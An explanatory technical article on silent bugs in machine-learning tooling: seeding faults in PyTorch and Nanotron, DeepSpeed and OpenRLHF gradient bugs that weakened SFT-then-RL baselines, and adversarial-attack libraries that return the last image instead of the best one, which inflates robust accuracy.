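The selection of the 18 bugs favoured mathematical faults, but many silent bugs occur elsewhere. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a program that checks PyTorch models for mistakes. The program could not detect 15 of 18 documented silent training errors because they lay outside the model, in places such as the training loop, the communication between GPUs and the seeding of data loaders. A data-loader seeding problem became widely known in April 2021.

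The bug involved data augmentation, which means altering training images at random, for example by cropping or mirroring them, to make the training data more varied. PyTorch can divide this work among several processes called workers. On Linux, the main program normally created each worker by copying itself, including the state of the random number generator in NumPy, a numerical library that many people used to write their augmentations. PyTorch gave each worker a different seed for PyTorch's own generator but did not reseed NumPy's, so all the workers drew the same "random" numbers from NumPy in the same order.

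PyTorch's release notes illustrate the problem using four data items, each given a random number between 1 and 10,000. One worker handles items 0 and 1, and another handles items 2 and 3. An epoch is one pass through the data.

| PyTorch version | Epoch | Item 0 | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8.1 | First | 340 | 7512 | 340 | 7512 |
| 1.8.1 | Second | 340 | 7512 | 340 | 7512 |
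| 1.9.0 | First | 8715 | 5555 | 6379 | 1432 |
| 1.9.0 | Second | 1374 | 996 | 143 | 3507 |

In version 1.8.1, the second worker repeats the first worker's numbers. The second epoch also repeats the first, because PyTorch starts new workers for it by copying the same unchanged state. If these numbers determined how to crop an image, then with eight workers, groups of eight images would get the same crop.

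The bug probably had a smaller effect than the example suggests, because training programs usually shuffle the images before every epoch. A given image would therefore tend to get a different crop each time, even though the list of crops stayed the same.

Tanel Pärnamaa drew attention to the problem in a Reddit post, reporting that it affected most of the thousands of public PyTorch projects he had analysed, including code from OpenAI and NVIDIA and PyTorch's own tutorial. *The quest for PRNG* (2021), a blog post from the following week, disputed that this was a bug. It pointed out that PyTorch's documentation warned that workers might return identical NumPy numbers and explained how to give each worker its own seed. On that view the fault was a poor default setting, although the effect was the same for anyone who had missed the warning.

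PyTorch 1.9, announced on June 15, 2021, changed the default so that workers automatically get independent NumPy seeds (PyTorch, 2021). The release notes list this under changes that may break existing code, not under bug fixes. A study that collected its bugs from the bug-fix sections, as Rivera-Landos and colleagues did for earlier versions, would have missed it.

### Adversarial training with the corrected data loader

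Suri wanted to know whether the repeated numbers had made adversarial training less effective. In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples to become harder to fool. Networks trained this way often show robust overfitting, in which they keep getting better at resisting attacks on the training images but get worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Researchers at DeepMind had proposed data augmentation to reduce this problem, so Suri reasoned that fixing the augmentation might improve robustness.

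For *Reassessing adversarial training with fixed data augmentation*, Suri trained networks on CIFAR-10 with no augmentation, with the faulty augmentation and with the corrected augmentation. He did this once with an ℓ∞ budget and once with an ℓ2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The smaller and larger test budgets in the table are 8/255 and 16/255 for ℓ∞, and 0.5 and 1 for ℓ2.

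| Budget type | Augmentation | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, smaller budget | Robust accuracy, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | None | 79.52% | 44.37% | 15.68% |
| ℓ∞ | Faulty | 86.32% | 51.40% | 17.48% |
| ℓ∞ | Corrected | 86.73% | 51.88% | 17.57% |
| ℓ2 | None | 78.19% | 61.74% | 42.83% |
| ℓ2 | Faulty | 80.56% | 67.20% | 51.14% |
| ℓ2 | Corrected | 81.07% | 67.62% | 51.22% |

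At 8/255, the bug fix raised robust accuracy by 0.48 points. Suri reports this as 0.4% and gives the larger ℓ∞ budget as 4/255. The 4/255 must be a mistake, because a smaller budget cannot lower robust accuracy from 52% to 18%. Even with the bug, augmentation raised robust accuracy by about 7 points, far more than the fix did. With ordinary training, the fix lowered accuracy from 94.72% to 94.62%.

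Suri thought the improvement might be real because all six figures for adversarial training went up, but those figures come from only two pairs of networks. If the fix had no effect, the corrected network would still score higher in both pairs about a quarter of the time. Suri acknowledged that the gains might be a coincidence and asked someone with more computing power to repeat the experiment on a larger scale.

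Repeated runs by other researchers give an idea of how large such chance differences can be. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. Robust accuracy ranged from 52.28% to 52.80%, a spread of 0.52 points, slightly more than Suri's gain of 0.48 points. One of the ten possible pairs of runs differs by at least that much. Accuracy without an attack varied by only 0.22 points. Judging by these runs, chance is a less likely explanation for Suri's gain of 0.41 points in that measure.

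Neither of Suri's gains, however, stands out against the variation between seeds in a second paper. *Robustifying $\ell_\infty$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) trained networks with four seeds and measured standard deviations of 0.61 points for robust accuracy and 0.27 points for accuracy without an attack. Its method adds random noise to the usual adversarial training, which may make its results more variable. Suri's ℓ∞ networks were also more accurate on unmodified images than those in either paper, so neither paper gives an exact comparison.

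Suri had one run per version. A proper test would need more, and how many depends heavily on the standard deviation assumed for robust accuracy. If it is about 0.2 points, four or five runs per version should usually be enough to detect a gain of 0.48 points, but if it is 0.61 points, the test needs about 26.

More runs would show whether the gain was real, but the experiment would also have to confirm that the bug was active. Suri uses PyTorch and NumPy together in nearly all of his projects, but the post does not list the augmentations or identify their random number generator. The bug never affected augmentations that used PyTorch's own generator.

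Suri also noted that 0.48 points is significant compared with the differences between methods on CIFAR-10 benchmarks. This is a good reason to fix the data loader, but it also means that rankings based on one run per method may reflect random variation between runs.

### Later experiments on language models

A similar bug later interrupted the training of a language model. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), by Hugging Face, a company that develops and hosts open AI models, describes the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The company planned to train it on 11 trillion tokens (pieces of text). After about 1 trillion, it was performing worse than the company's older model had at the same stage, although the older model had only 1.7 billion parameters. The loss was still falling, and there was nothing unusual in the logs.

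The team suspected tensor parallelism, which splits the weights of each layer between GPUs, because SmolLM3 needed two GPUs to hold its weights, while the older model had fitted on one. To test this, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's settings, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with tensor parallelism had a consistently higher loss and lower benchmark scores.

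The cause was a seeding mistake in Nanotron, the training framework. Both GPUs used the same seed, so the two parts of a layer started with correlated weights instead of independent ones. After the team gave each GPU its own seed, the versions with and without tensor parallelism matched. They then restarted SmolLM3's training from the beginning.

This is stronger evidence than either 2021 experiment provided. The version without tensor parallelism showed how the model should have behaved, and the gap closed when the team corrected the seeds. Hugging Face does not report how much results varied between repeated runs, but chance is less likely to explain a gap that persists throughout training than a small difference in a final score.

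The team missed the bug in earlier tests because it had used tensor parallelism in every trial run of the 3-billion-parameter model. Comparisons among those runs looked sensible because the bug affected all of them. A bug is more likely to distort a comparison when it affects only one side, as a DeepSpeed bug did when it lowered the baselines of several papers.

Two versions of a model can train for a long time before their results diverge. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared correct and faulty training in Megatron-LM. The faulty version sometimes looked up the wrong numerical representation for a word when it ran on several GPUs. The two loss curves took 4,000 training steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3%.

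Their tool, TTrace, looks for differences inside the model after a single step. It gives a trusted single-GPU version and the version under test the same starting weights and data, then compares the outputs and gradients of each part of the model. TTrace first runs the trusted version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of a rounding error. The differences between these two runs show how much rounding alone might alter each value. If the version under test differs from the trusted one by much more than that, it suggests a bug. The tool detected 11 known silent bugs in Megatron-LM and three new ones.

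With a similar check, Rivera-Landos and colleagues could have found out which of their 18 bugs changed anything inside VGG-X before they trained it up to 100 times for each bug. They would still have needed the training runs, because a difference after one step doesn't show how much the finished model's accuracy will change, or in which direction.

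## A training-library bug that lowered the baselines of several papers

In April 2026, Limozin, Durech and colleagues reported in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that a bug in DeepSpeed had made a standard way of training language models look worse than it is. Several papers had used the weakened version as a baseline and concluded that newer methods were better. After Limozin and colleagues fixed this bug and a smaller one in another library, the standard method scored higher than the newer ones on mathematics tests. The DeepSpeed bug alone had lowered its score by about five points, whereas Rivera-Landos and colleagues had found no effect they could attribute to any of 18 PyTorch bugs.

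These tests measure mathematical reasoning, not resistance to attack. But the bugs are in general-purpose training code, so they could also weaken a model that a security researcher trains to refuse harmful requests.

### The standard method and its rivals

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a language model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The standard recipe is SFT followed by RL.

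Mixed-policy methods combine SFT and RL in a single stage. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which trains on one expert solution and seven of the model's own attempts at each problem. ReLIFT collects the problems that the model fails to solve and occasionally pauses RL to run SFT on them. *SRFT* applies both at every step and weights them by how uncertain the model is. Limozin and colleagues also examined Prefix-RFT, which gives the model the beginning of an expert solution to continue, and HPT, which uses SFT only when all the model's attempts fail.

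LUFFY's reported advantage was fairly small. Its code repository, *LUFFY* (ElliottYan, 2025), lists average scores on six mathematics tests: 44.1 for SFT alone, 48.2 for SFT followed by RL, and 50.1 for LUFFY. A fault that lowered the SFT model's score by more than a couple of points could therefore have changed the ranking.

### How DeepSpeed lost most of the gradient

A model's weights are normally updated after each batch of examples, but a large batch may not fit in a GPU's memory. Gradient accumulation avoids this by splitting the batch into micro-batches. The program computes a gradient for each micro-batch, adds the gradients and only then updates the weights. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation page *Gradient accumulation*, four micro-batches of eight examples replace one batch of 32.

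The optimizer is the part of the program that uses the gradient to update the weights. It needs a lot of memory because it stores extra numbers for every weight. DeepSpeed's ZeRO system splits this data among the GPUs, and *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes how to move the optimizer out of GPU memory. The GPU still runs the forward and backward passes, but the main processor (CPU) stores and updates a more precise copy of the weights, so the gradients have to move from GPU to CPU memory before the optimizer can use them.

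Because of the bug, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradient to the CPU in the first two of ZeRO's three stages. The later gradients accumulated on the GPU but never reached the optimizer.

Suppose four micro-batches give gradients of −0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 for one weight. The program divides each by four so that their sum is the average for the whole batch:

$$\text{correct: }\frac{-0.4+0.8+0.6+0.6}{4}=0.4,\qquad \text{faulty: }\frac{-0.4}{4}=-0.1$$

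Training moves each weight against its gradient, so the correct gradient would lower this weight, while the faulty one raises it. The first micro-batch's gradient will often be closer to the others than in this example, and over many updates the faulty gradient still points in roughly the right direction. But it is noisier because it reflects only a quarter of the examples.

The faulty gradient also tends to be too small, since the program still divides it by four. Adam, the optimizer that LUFFY's SFT command selects, largely compensates because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This may have helped hide the bug, since the model kept learning at a plausible speed.

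The GPU ran a forward and a backward pass for all four micro-batches, including the three whose gradients were discarded, so three quarters of that computation had no effect on the weights. LUFFY's SFT command implies a larger loss. It sets a batch size of 64 on eight GPUs, with one example per GPU at a time, which makes eight micro-batches per update. With the bug active, seven eighths of the gradient computation was wasted. The repository lists the SFT run at 24 hours on eight GPUs, so as many as 168 of the 192 GPU-hours could have been wasted.

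### Averaging averages

The second bug was in OpenRLHF, a training library that can use DeepSpeed. A language model's loss is an average over the tokens it is learning to predict, and some batches contain many more tokens than others. Suppose one batch has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. OpenRLHF would give the two means equal weight:

$$\text{faulty: }\frac{2.0+1.0}{2}=1.5,\qquad \text{correct: }\frac{100\times2.0+900\times1.0}{100+900}=1.1$$

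Each token in the short batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. If the two losses were swapped, the faulty average would still be 1.5, but the correct one would be 1.9, so the bug can make the reported loss too high or too low. Even if both batches had the same mean loss, and the reported loss was therefore correct, the gradient would still give too much weight to the short batch. A similar averaging bug in Keras affected only the reported loss, but this one also changes what the model learns.

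In OpenRLHF, the unequal batches were on different GPUs. Each GPU averaged the loss over its own tokens, and the library then averaged the gradients across GPUs. In the corrected version, each GPU adds up its losses and divides by the total number of tokens on all GPUs. It then multiplies by the number of GPUs, because the later averaging step divides by that number. With the two batches above on two GPUs, the values are 2 × 200/1,000 = 0.4 and 2 × 900/1,000 = 1.8, which average to the correct 1.1.

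Hugging Face's Transformers library had contained the same mistake. In *Bugs in LLM Training*, Daniel and Michael Han (2024) credit one person with discovering it in 2021 and another with rediscovering it in October 2024. The Hans, who develop the fine-tuning library Unsloth, tested splits ranging from one batch of 16 examples to sixteen micro-batches of one. The loss should have been the same each time, but it rose with the number of micro-batches. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves matched, which showed that the fault was in that step.

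They also offer a proof that the faulty loss is always higher, at least for two micro-batches of two texts. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss regardless of length, so short texts have a higher mean loss. That may often be roughly true, but the swapped example shows that it isn't always. The Hans also found that the faulty method changed the trained weights, but did not test whether the resulting model performed worse.

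Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) followed a day later. The company called the problem "mostly a default that should be updated by the end-user", but changed the code within 24 hours. Two weeks later, Zachary Mueller of the Transformers team warned in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024) that the same error occurs when training on several GPUs, because no GPU has the others' token counts. An exact correction requires extra communication between GPUs, which takes time, so he let users decide whether they needed it. Version 0.9.10 of OpenRLHF, which Limozin and colleagues examined in 2026, still had the multi-GPU error.

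The Transformers correction also works only if the model's own code uses the total token count. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives the example of NemotronH, whose code does not use the count, so its loss and gradients grow with the number of micro-batches unless the user changes a default setting.

### Fixing the bugs separately

To separate the effects of the two bugs, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using OpenRLHF and DeepSpeed with both bugs present, with each fixed alone, and with both fixed. They also trained it in verl, an independent framework that has neither bug. All runs used only SFT.

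| Software | Optimizer bug | Loss-averaging bug | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed | Present | Present | 48.3 |
| OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed | Present | Fixed | 49.1 |
| OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed | Fixed | Present | 53.4 |
| OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed | Fixed | Fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | Absent | Absent | 53.8 |

Fixing the optimizer bug alone recovered 5.1 of the 5.7 points. The repaired software's results closely match verl's, which is good evidence that it works, because the two frameworks are unlikely to share an unknown fault of the same size. The loss-averaging fix added only 0.6 to 0.8 points. That gain could be real, but it is small enough that repeated training runs would be useful.

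The two bugs may not explain all of the difference from the published baseline. On the same six tests that LUFFY's repository lists, the SFT model that Limozin and colleagues trained with verl averaged 52.2, 8.1 points above the published 44.1. (The 52.2 also differs from the 53.8 in the table, so scores from the two experiments are not directly comparable.) The original run may have lost more of its gradient. Limozin and colleagues had 16 GPUs, so if they also gave each GPU one example at a time, their batches of 64 needed four micro-batches instead of eight.

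### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then added RL to the correctly trained SFT models and compared the resulting models with the five mixed-policy methods. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that is much weaker at mathematics. For Qwen, they also included three out-of-distribution tests, which cover science and general knowledge instead of the mathematics in the training data.

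| Training method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, out-of-distribution | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | Not reported |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Best mixed-policy method | 53.2 (SRFT) | 62.5 (SRFT) | 21.5 (HPT) |

On mathematics, the standard recipe beat the best competing method by 3.8 points with Qwen and 22.2 points with Llama. SFT alone beat LUFFY's published score of 50.1 with Qwen and every competing method's score with Llama. The shorter version of the recipe also used less compute, with an estimated 3.63 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations for Qwen, compared with 6.65 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.76 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT.

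The 22.2 points are a difference between methods, not a measure of the bugs' effect. Llama solves few difficult problems at first, so RL has few successes to learn from. When Limozin and colleagues trained Llama with LUFFY and ReLIFT, neither method exceeded 30% of the available reward in 500 steps, whereas the model already trained with SFT started RL at about 60%.

Differences in test conditions may also explain part of the gap. The Llama scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from the original papers, which used a different chat template (the standard text placed around each question). The lead over HPT was about 31 points on the MATH-500 test but only 1.9 on Minerva. Limozin and colleagues also used a single seed for some of their own runs of rival methods, which hardly matters for a gap of more than 20 points but makes smaller differences less certain.

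The SRFT researchers trained their SFT baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used, so at least part of SRFT's reported lead came from this setting. Fixing DeepSpeed would not correct that comparison. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) raises the possibility that a low learning rate may also have hurt the released SRFT model. Its researchers could not settle this by retraining, because SRFT kept collapsing in the third-party code they tried. Even so, SRFT stayed 2.6 points ahead of the standard recipe on the out-of-distribution tests.

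The evidence that the bugs affected the other four papers also varies. LUFFY's repository contains the SFT command, including the setting that moves the optimizer to the CPU. Prefix-RFT took its SFT baselines from LUFFY, so it reports the same low scores whether or not its own experiments used the faulty software. ReLIFT used LLaMA-Factory, a library that the DeepSpeed bug can affect, but its exact settings have not been released. HPT gives no details of its SFT setup. Limozin and colleagues assumed that both ReLIFT and HPT had the same problem.

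The corrected results overturn the published comparisons on mathematics, but mixed-policy training could still improve a model that has already had good SFT. None of the five papers tested this combination, because they proposed a single stage as an alternative to SFT followed by RL.

### From the 2024 code change to the repair

The optimizer bug came from an attempt to repair gradient accumulation. In September 2024 DeepSpeed's developers noticed that a counter in the offloading code was inconsistent. With four micro-batches, it ran 1, 2, 3, 4 for the first update and 0, 1, 2, 3 for every later one. The program used this counter to decide whether to copy a gradient or add it to earlier ones, so it handled some gradients wrongly. Their fix, *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, made the counter consistent and rewrote the conditions for copying and adding. DeepSpeed then copied gradients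 to the CPU only when the counter was at 0.

Someone pointed out the new bug in a comment on that change, but it remained in DeepSpeed for about a year and a half. Limozin eventually fixed it with *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, which the DeepSpeed maintainers merged. He had compared the gradient norm, a measure of the gradient's size, in four setups: the faulty version, the repaired version, DeepSpeed with the optimizer on the GPU, and verl. The faulty version gave a much smaller norm, while the repaired version matched the last two setups.

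Checking the first training loss would probably have missed the bug, because the bug left the forward pass intact and the program calculates that loss before it changes any weights. *ATTUNE* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to speed up language-model training, tested this kind of check on runs with known faults by comparing the loss at the first step with the expected value. The check caught a fault that shifted the labels by one token, which raised the loss by at least 190%. It did not catch a fault that skipped combining gradients from different GPUs, which changed the loss by 0.00%.

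DeepSpeed's gradient code had other faults of this kind. *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* describes a bug in which the offloaded optimizer kept only the last gradient if a program ran several backward passes before an update. In another case, DeepSpeed left the last micro-batch out of the average across GPUs. The resulting error, as a share of the gradient for one update, was

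$$\frac{\text{number of GPUs}-1}{\text{number of GPUs}}\times\frac{1}{\text{number of micro-batches}}.$$

With eight GPUs and four micro-batches, this is 7/8 × 1/4, or about 22%. Users could notice this bug because splitting the same batch differently made the loss curves diverge, much as the Hans had found with Transformers.

### Responses from other researchers

*CroCo* (2026), a paper on training multilingual models, explains in an appendix why neither of the two bugs affected its results.

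The Hugging Face page for Limozin and colleagues' paper has no comments, so the five mixed-policy teams do not appear to have replied there. This is weak evidence that they haven't responded, because they could have replied elsewhere or corrected their papers without mentioning it on that page. Three of the five papers had already been accepted at major conferences (LUFFY at NeurIPS 2025, ReLIFT and SRFT at ICLR 2026), so people who read the conference versions might not see a correction posted somewhere else.

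LUFFY is still used as a baseline. *MOER* (2026), an October paper that proposes another mixed-policy method, reports an average of 45.9 on a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 44.8 for LUFFY. This comparison does not include the standard recipe, SFT followed by RL, so it does not show whether the new method beats that recipe at that size.

### Scoring software can also distort baselines

Bugs in the software that scores a model can have the same effect as bugs in training. *Faster and Better?* (2026), a study of methods for speeding up AI models that control robots, fixed bugs in the benchmarks and re-tested the unmodified baseline alongside three faster versions. On one group of tasks, the baseline's success rate rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, which moved it from last place to first.

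In an earlier case, *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2022) found that the choice of image-resizing function could substantially change the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), even when the generated images were identical. FID is a common score for image generators that compares generated pictures with real ones. Software that calculates it first resizes every picture to suit a neural network. Shrinking a picture properly requires blending neighbouring pixels, but several popular libraries did too little of this. For example, a picture of alternating black and white columns becomes entirely black or white if the software keeps every second column, but grey if it blends them. A researcher who compared a new generator's score with a published one could therefore mistake a difference between resizing functions for a difference between generators.

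## Running the same attack from different libraries

The choice of attack library can change a model's measured robust accuracy. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021; final version at NeurIPS 2022) showed that the PGD attack in four popular libraries could find an adversarial example and then discard it. Cinà and colleagues later ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit on computation. One attack scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in ART. The team attributed the gap to a default setting, not a coding error.

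### Returning the last image tried

Suppose PGD takes five steps on a picture of a cat:

| Step | Loss | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | Cat |
| 1 | 0.3 | Cat |
| 2 | 0.6 | Cat |
| 3 | 0.9 | Dog |
| 4 | 1.2 | Dog |
| 5 | 0.5 | Cat |

Steps 3 and 4 both produce adversarial examples, but the attack returns the image from step 5. The model classifies that image correctly, so the researcher records the attack as having failed on the cat picture. Pintor and colleagues found this behaviour in Foolbox 3.3.3, CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0 and Torchattacks 3.2.6, which they describe as the four most-used Python libraries for making adversarial examples.

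If the loss changes sharply over a short distance, a step of fixed size can overshoot and take the search out of a region where the attack succeeds. This seems to be rare on ordinary models. Pintor and colleagues tested 100 images on an undefended network and 100 on an adversarially trained one, and found no case where the search reached a successful point and then lost it. The fault matters more for defences that make the loss jagged or random, which PGD already struggles against.

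The fix is to keep a copy of the best adversarial example found so far and return that, which in the example is the image from step 4. This adds little computation because PGD already computes the model's output for each image when calculating the gradient. Only the last image needs an extra forward pass. Researchers can also do this in a wrapper around the attack, without changing the library's code.

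AutoAttack had a related problem. It returned the original image when it found no adversarial example. This is harmless when researchers attack a model directly, but some experiments build the images on one model and try them on another. An altered image that fails to fool the first model might still fool the second, and returning the original leaves that untested.

The code published with Torchattacks' documentation in July 2026 still had the last-image fault. Its loop runs the model on each image before updating it, so the image it returns is the only one not run through the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) also describes returning the last result as common in existing libraries, without naming any. Users of Foolbox, CleverHans or ART therefore have reason to check their own version.

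Older results may need checking too. An early TensorFlow version of CleverHans passes only the newest image from one step to the next, so the fault probably predates version 4.0.0. Foolbox users could once avoid the fault with an option, listed on the version 2.3 documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*, that stopped a run as soon as it found an adversarial example.

Robust accuracy depends on whether any image within the budget fools the model, so it is overestimated when an attack finds such an image but returns one that does not. The libraries can still be defended as implementing PGD as published, since the algorithm is simply a repeated update.

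### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues wrote automatic tests for this fault and five other ways in which a gradient attack can fail.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the program cannot compute it | Treat the troublesome part of the model as if it passed gradients through unchanged |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random changes |
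| Silent success | The returned image fails, but another image on the path succeeded | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no perturbation budget | Change the loss |

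The silent-success test needs the image that the attack returned, x*, and every image on its path, from the starting image x₀ to the last one xₙ. With f for the model's answer and y for the true label, the indicator is

$$I_3(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x^*)=y \text{ and } f(x_j)\ne y \text{ for at least one } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the cat example, the model correctly classifies x*, the image from step 5, but misclassifies x₃, so the indicator is 1. It would be 0 if the model had also misclassified the last image, because the attack would then have reported its success. It would also be 0 if the model had classified the image as a cat at every step, because the attack would never have succeeded.

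The incomplete-optimization test tracks the best loss so far. If that loss improves by 1.5 over the whole run and by 0.3 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 20% of the improvement. This is far above the 1% threshold, so the attack probably stopped too early.

An attack without a perturbation budget should always succeed, because it can turn a picture of a cat into a perfect picture of a dog. If it fails, the search is stuck, and results from the same search within a small budget are weak evidence about the model's robustness.

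Two of the tests need thresholds, which the team set using the same models it then evaluated. The choice of threshold hardly matters in the test for unstable predictions. The average change in loss was 0.41 and 1.00 for the two noisy defences and at most 0.03 for the other seven models, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 would have separated the two groups.

### Seven defences tested again

The team then repeated the attacks from seven published defences, using 100 images for each, and applied the remedies that the indicators suggested.

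| Defence | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, repaired attack | Indicators triggered by the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |
| Input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization |
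| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | Transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |

(For JPEG compression the paper's text gives 0.01%, which is impossible with 100 images. Its table has 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

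These defences are a poor guide to how often evaluations go wrong, because the team chose most of them for their known flaws. Deep neural rejection is the exception, as nobody had previously found a problem with its evaluation. Four of the seven people who found one had helped to invent the defence.

k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs of each layer in a network and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps about and its gradient is a bad guide. Pintor and colleagues made three repairs at once. They averaged the loss over 2,000 random changes to the image, took more steps and returned the best image. Robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9%, and even that may be too high, because two of the indicators still showed problems.

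The last-image fault probably accounts for a substantial part of this drop. The original attack had a silent-success rate of 23%, and each of those images wrongly counted towards the 67%. Returning the best image and changing nothing else would therefore have given about

$$67\%-23\%=44\%.$$

This is a calculation from the paper's table, and the team did not report that experiment. On these figures, the library fault accounts for about 23 of the 58 points, and the other two repairs account for the rest.

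The same subtraction does not work for input transformations, a defence that alters each picture at random before classifying it. Its silent-success rate was 33% and its robust accuracy was 32%, but every silent success should also count as robust. Randomness may explain the mismatch, since the model can classify the same image differently on different runs. It also makes the best image less trustworthy, because an attack that tries many images will eventually get a wrong answer by chance. Running the model several times on the returned image would show whether it fools the defence reliably.

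The other five evaluations failed for reasons unrelated to the last image. The attack on ensemble diversity took ten steps of 0.003 from the original image, so it could not have reached the edge of its 0.031 budget even if every step had gone in the same direction. With 100 steps, robust accuracy dropped from 48% to 0%. The evaluations of deep neural rejection and "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" used versions of PGD without the sign function, so small gradients produced very small steps.

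Silent successes also occur outside image recognition. The team attacked MalConv, a neural network that detects malicious Windows programs, and found silent successes for 12% of the programs. The measured robust accuracy was 26%.

Pintor and colleagues also tested six newer image classifiers, five of them from RobustBench. The attack on each classifier failed on some images even with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and the team called all six evaluations unreliable. Such failures are a good reason to try other attacks, but the indicator that detects them doesn't estimate how far robust accuracy would fall. A clean result on all six indicators doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound either, because they detect only known problems.

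### How AttackBench compares implementations

The indicators examine one attack at a time. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, compares many implementations on the same nine models. Five were trained on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The implementations came from the attack inventors' original code and from six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and Adversarial Library (AdvLib). The team kept the default settings, with few exceptions.

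Each attack could use 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. To enforce this limit without editing the libraries, the team placed each model in a wrapper that counts passes. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without an error but makes no more progress.

AttackBench's wrapper also saves the best adversarial example from each run. This is sensible for comparing searches, but it corrects the fault in libraries that return the last image instead of the best one. Those libraries can therefore perform worse in ordinary use than in AttackBench.

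PGD keeps its change to the input within a fixed budget, while some other attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model. To compare the two, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack at ten budgets. They doubled the budget after a failure and halved it after a success until they had a range to search, then narrowed that range.

They scored the results against an imaginary best attack, which uses the smallest successful change that any tested implementation found for each image. The optimality score is

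$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}},\qquad A=\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon.$$

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack fools the model on every image. A is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, and it is smaller for stronger attacks.

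Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. Another attack needs changes of 1 and 3 for the first two images and fails on the others. Each image adds to robust accuracy until the budget reaches the change that fools the model, so the area equals the average change, with a failure counted as 4:

$$A_{\text{best}}=\frac{1+2+3+4}{4}=2.5,\qquad A_{\text{attack}}=\frac{1+3+4+4}{4}=3,\qquad \text{optimality}=\frac{4-3}{4-2.5}\approx 67\%.$$

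An attack that matches the best known change on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds should score 0%. The team ranked the implementations by their average score across the models.

Even plain PGD varied between libraries. The table gives its optimality with an ℓ∞ budget on three defended CIFAR-10 models.

| Library | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | k-winners-take-all |
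|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 94.2% | 97.3% | 81.9% |
| Foolbox | 93.4% | 96.5% | 76.0% |
| ART | 95.0% | 85.3% | 86.6% |
| DeepRobust | 94.7% | 85.4% | 81.7% |
| Torchattacks | 94.5% | 85.1% | 80.9% |

Foolbox was 11 points ahead of ART on the second model and 11 points behind it on the third. A researcher who chose the library that did best against one defence could easily end up using the weaker attack against the next.

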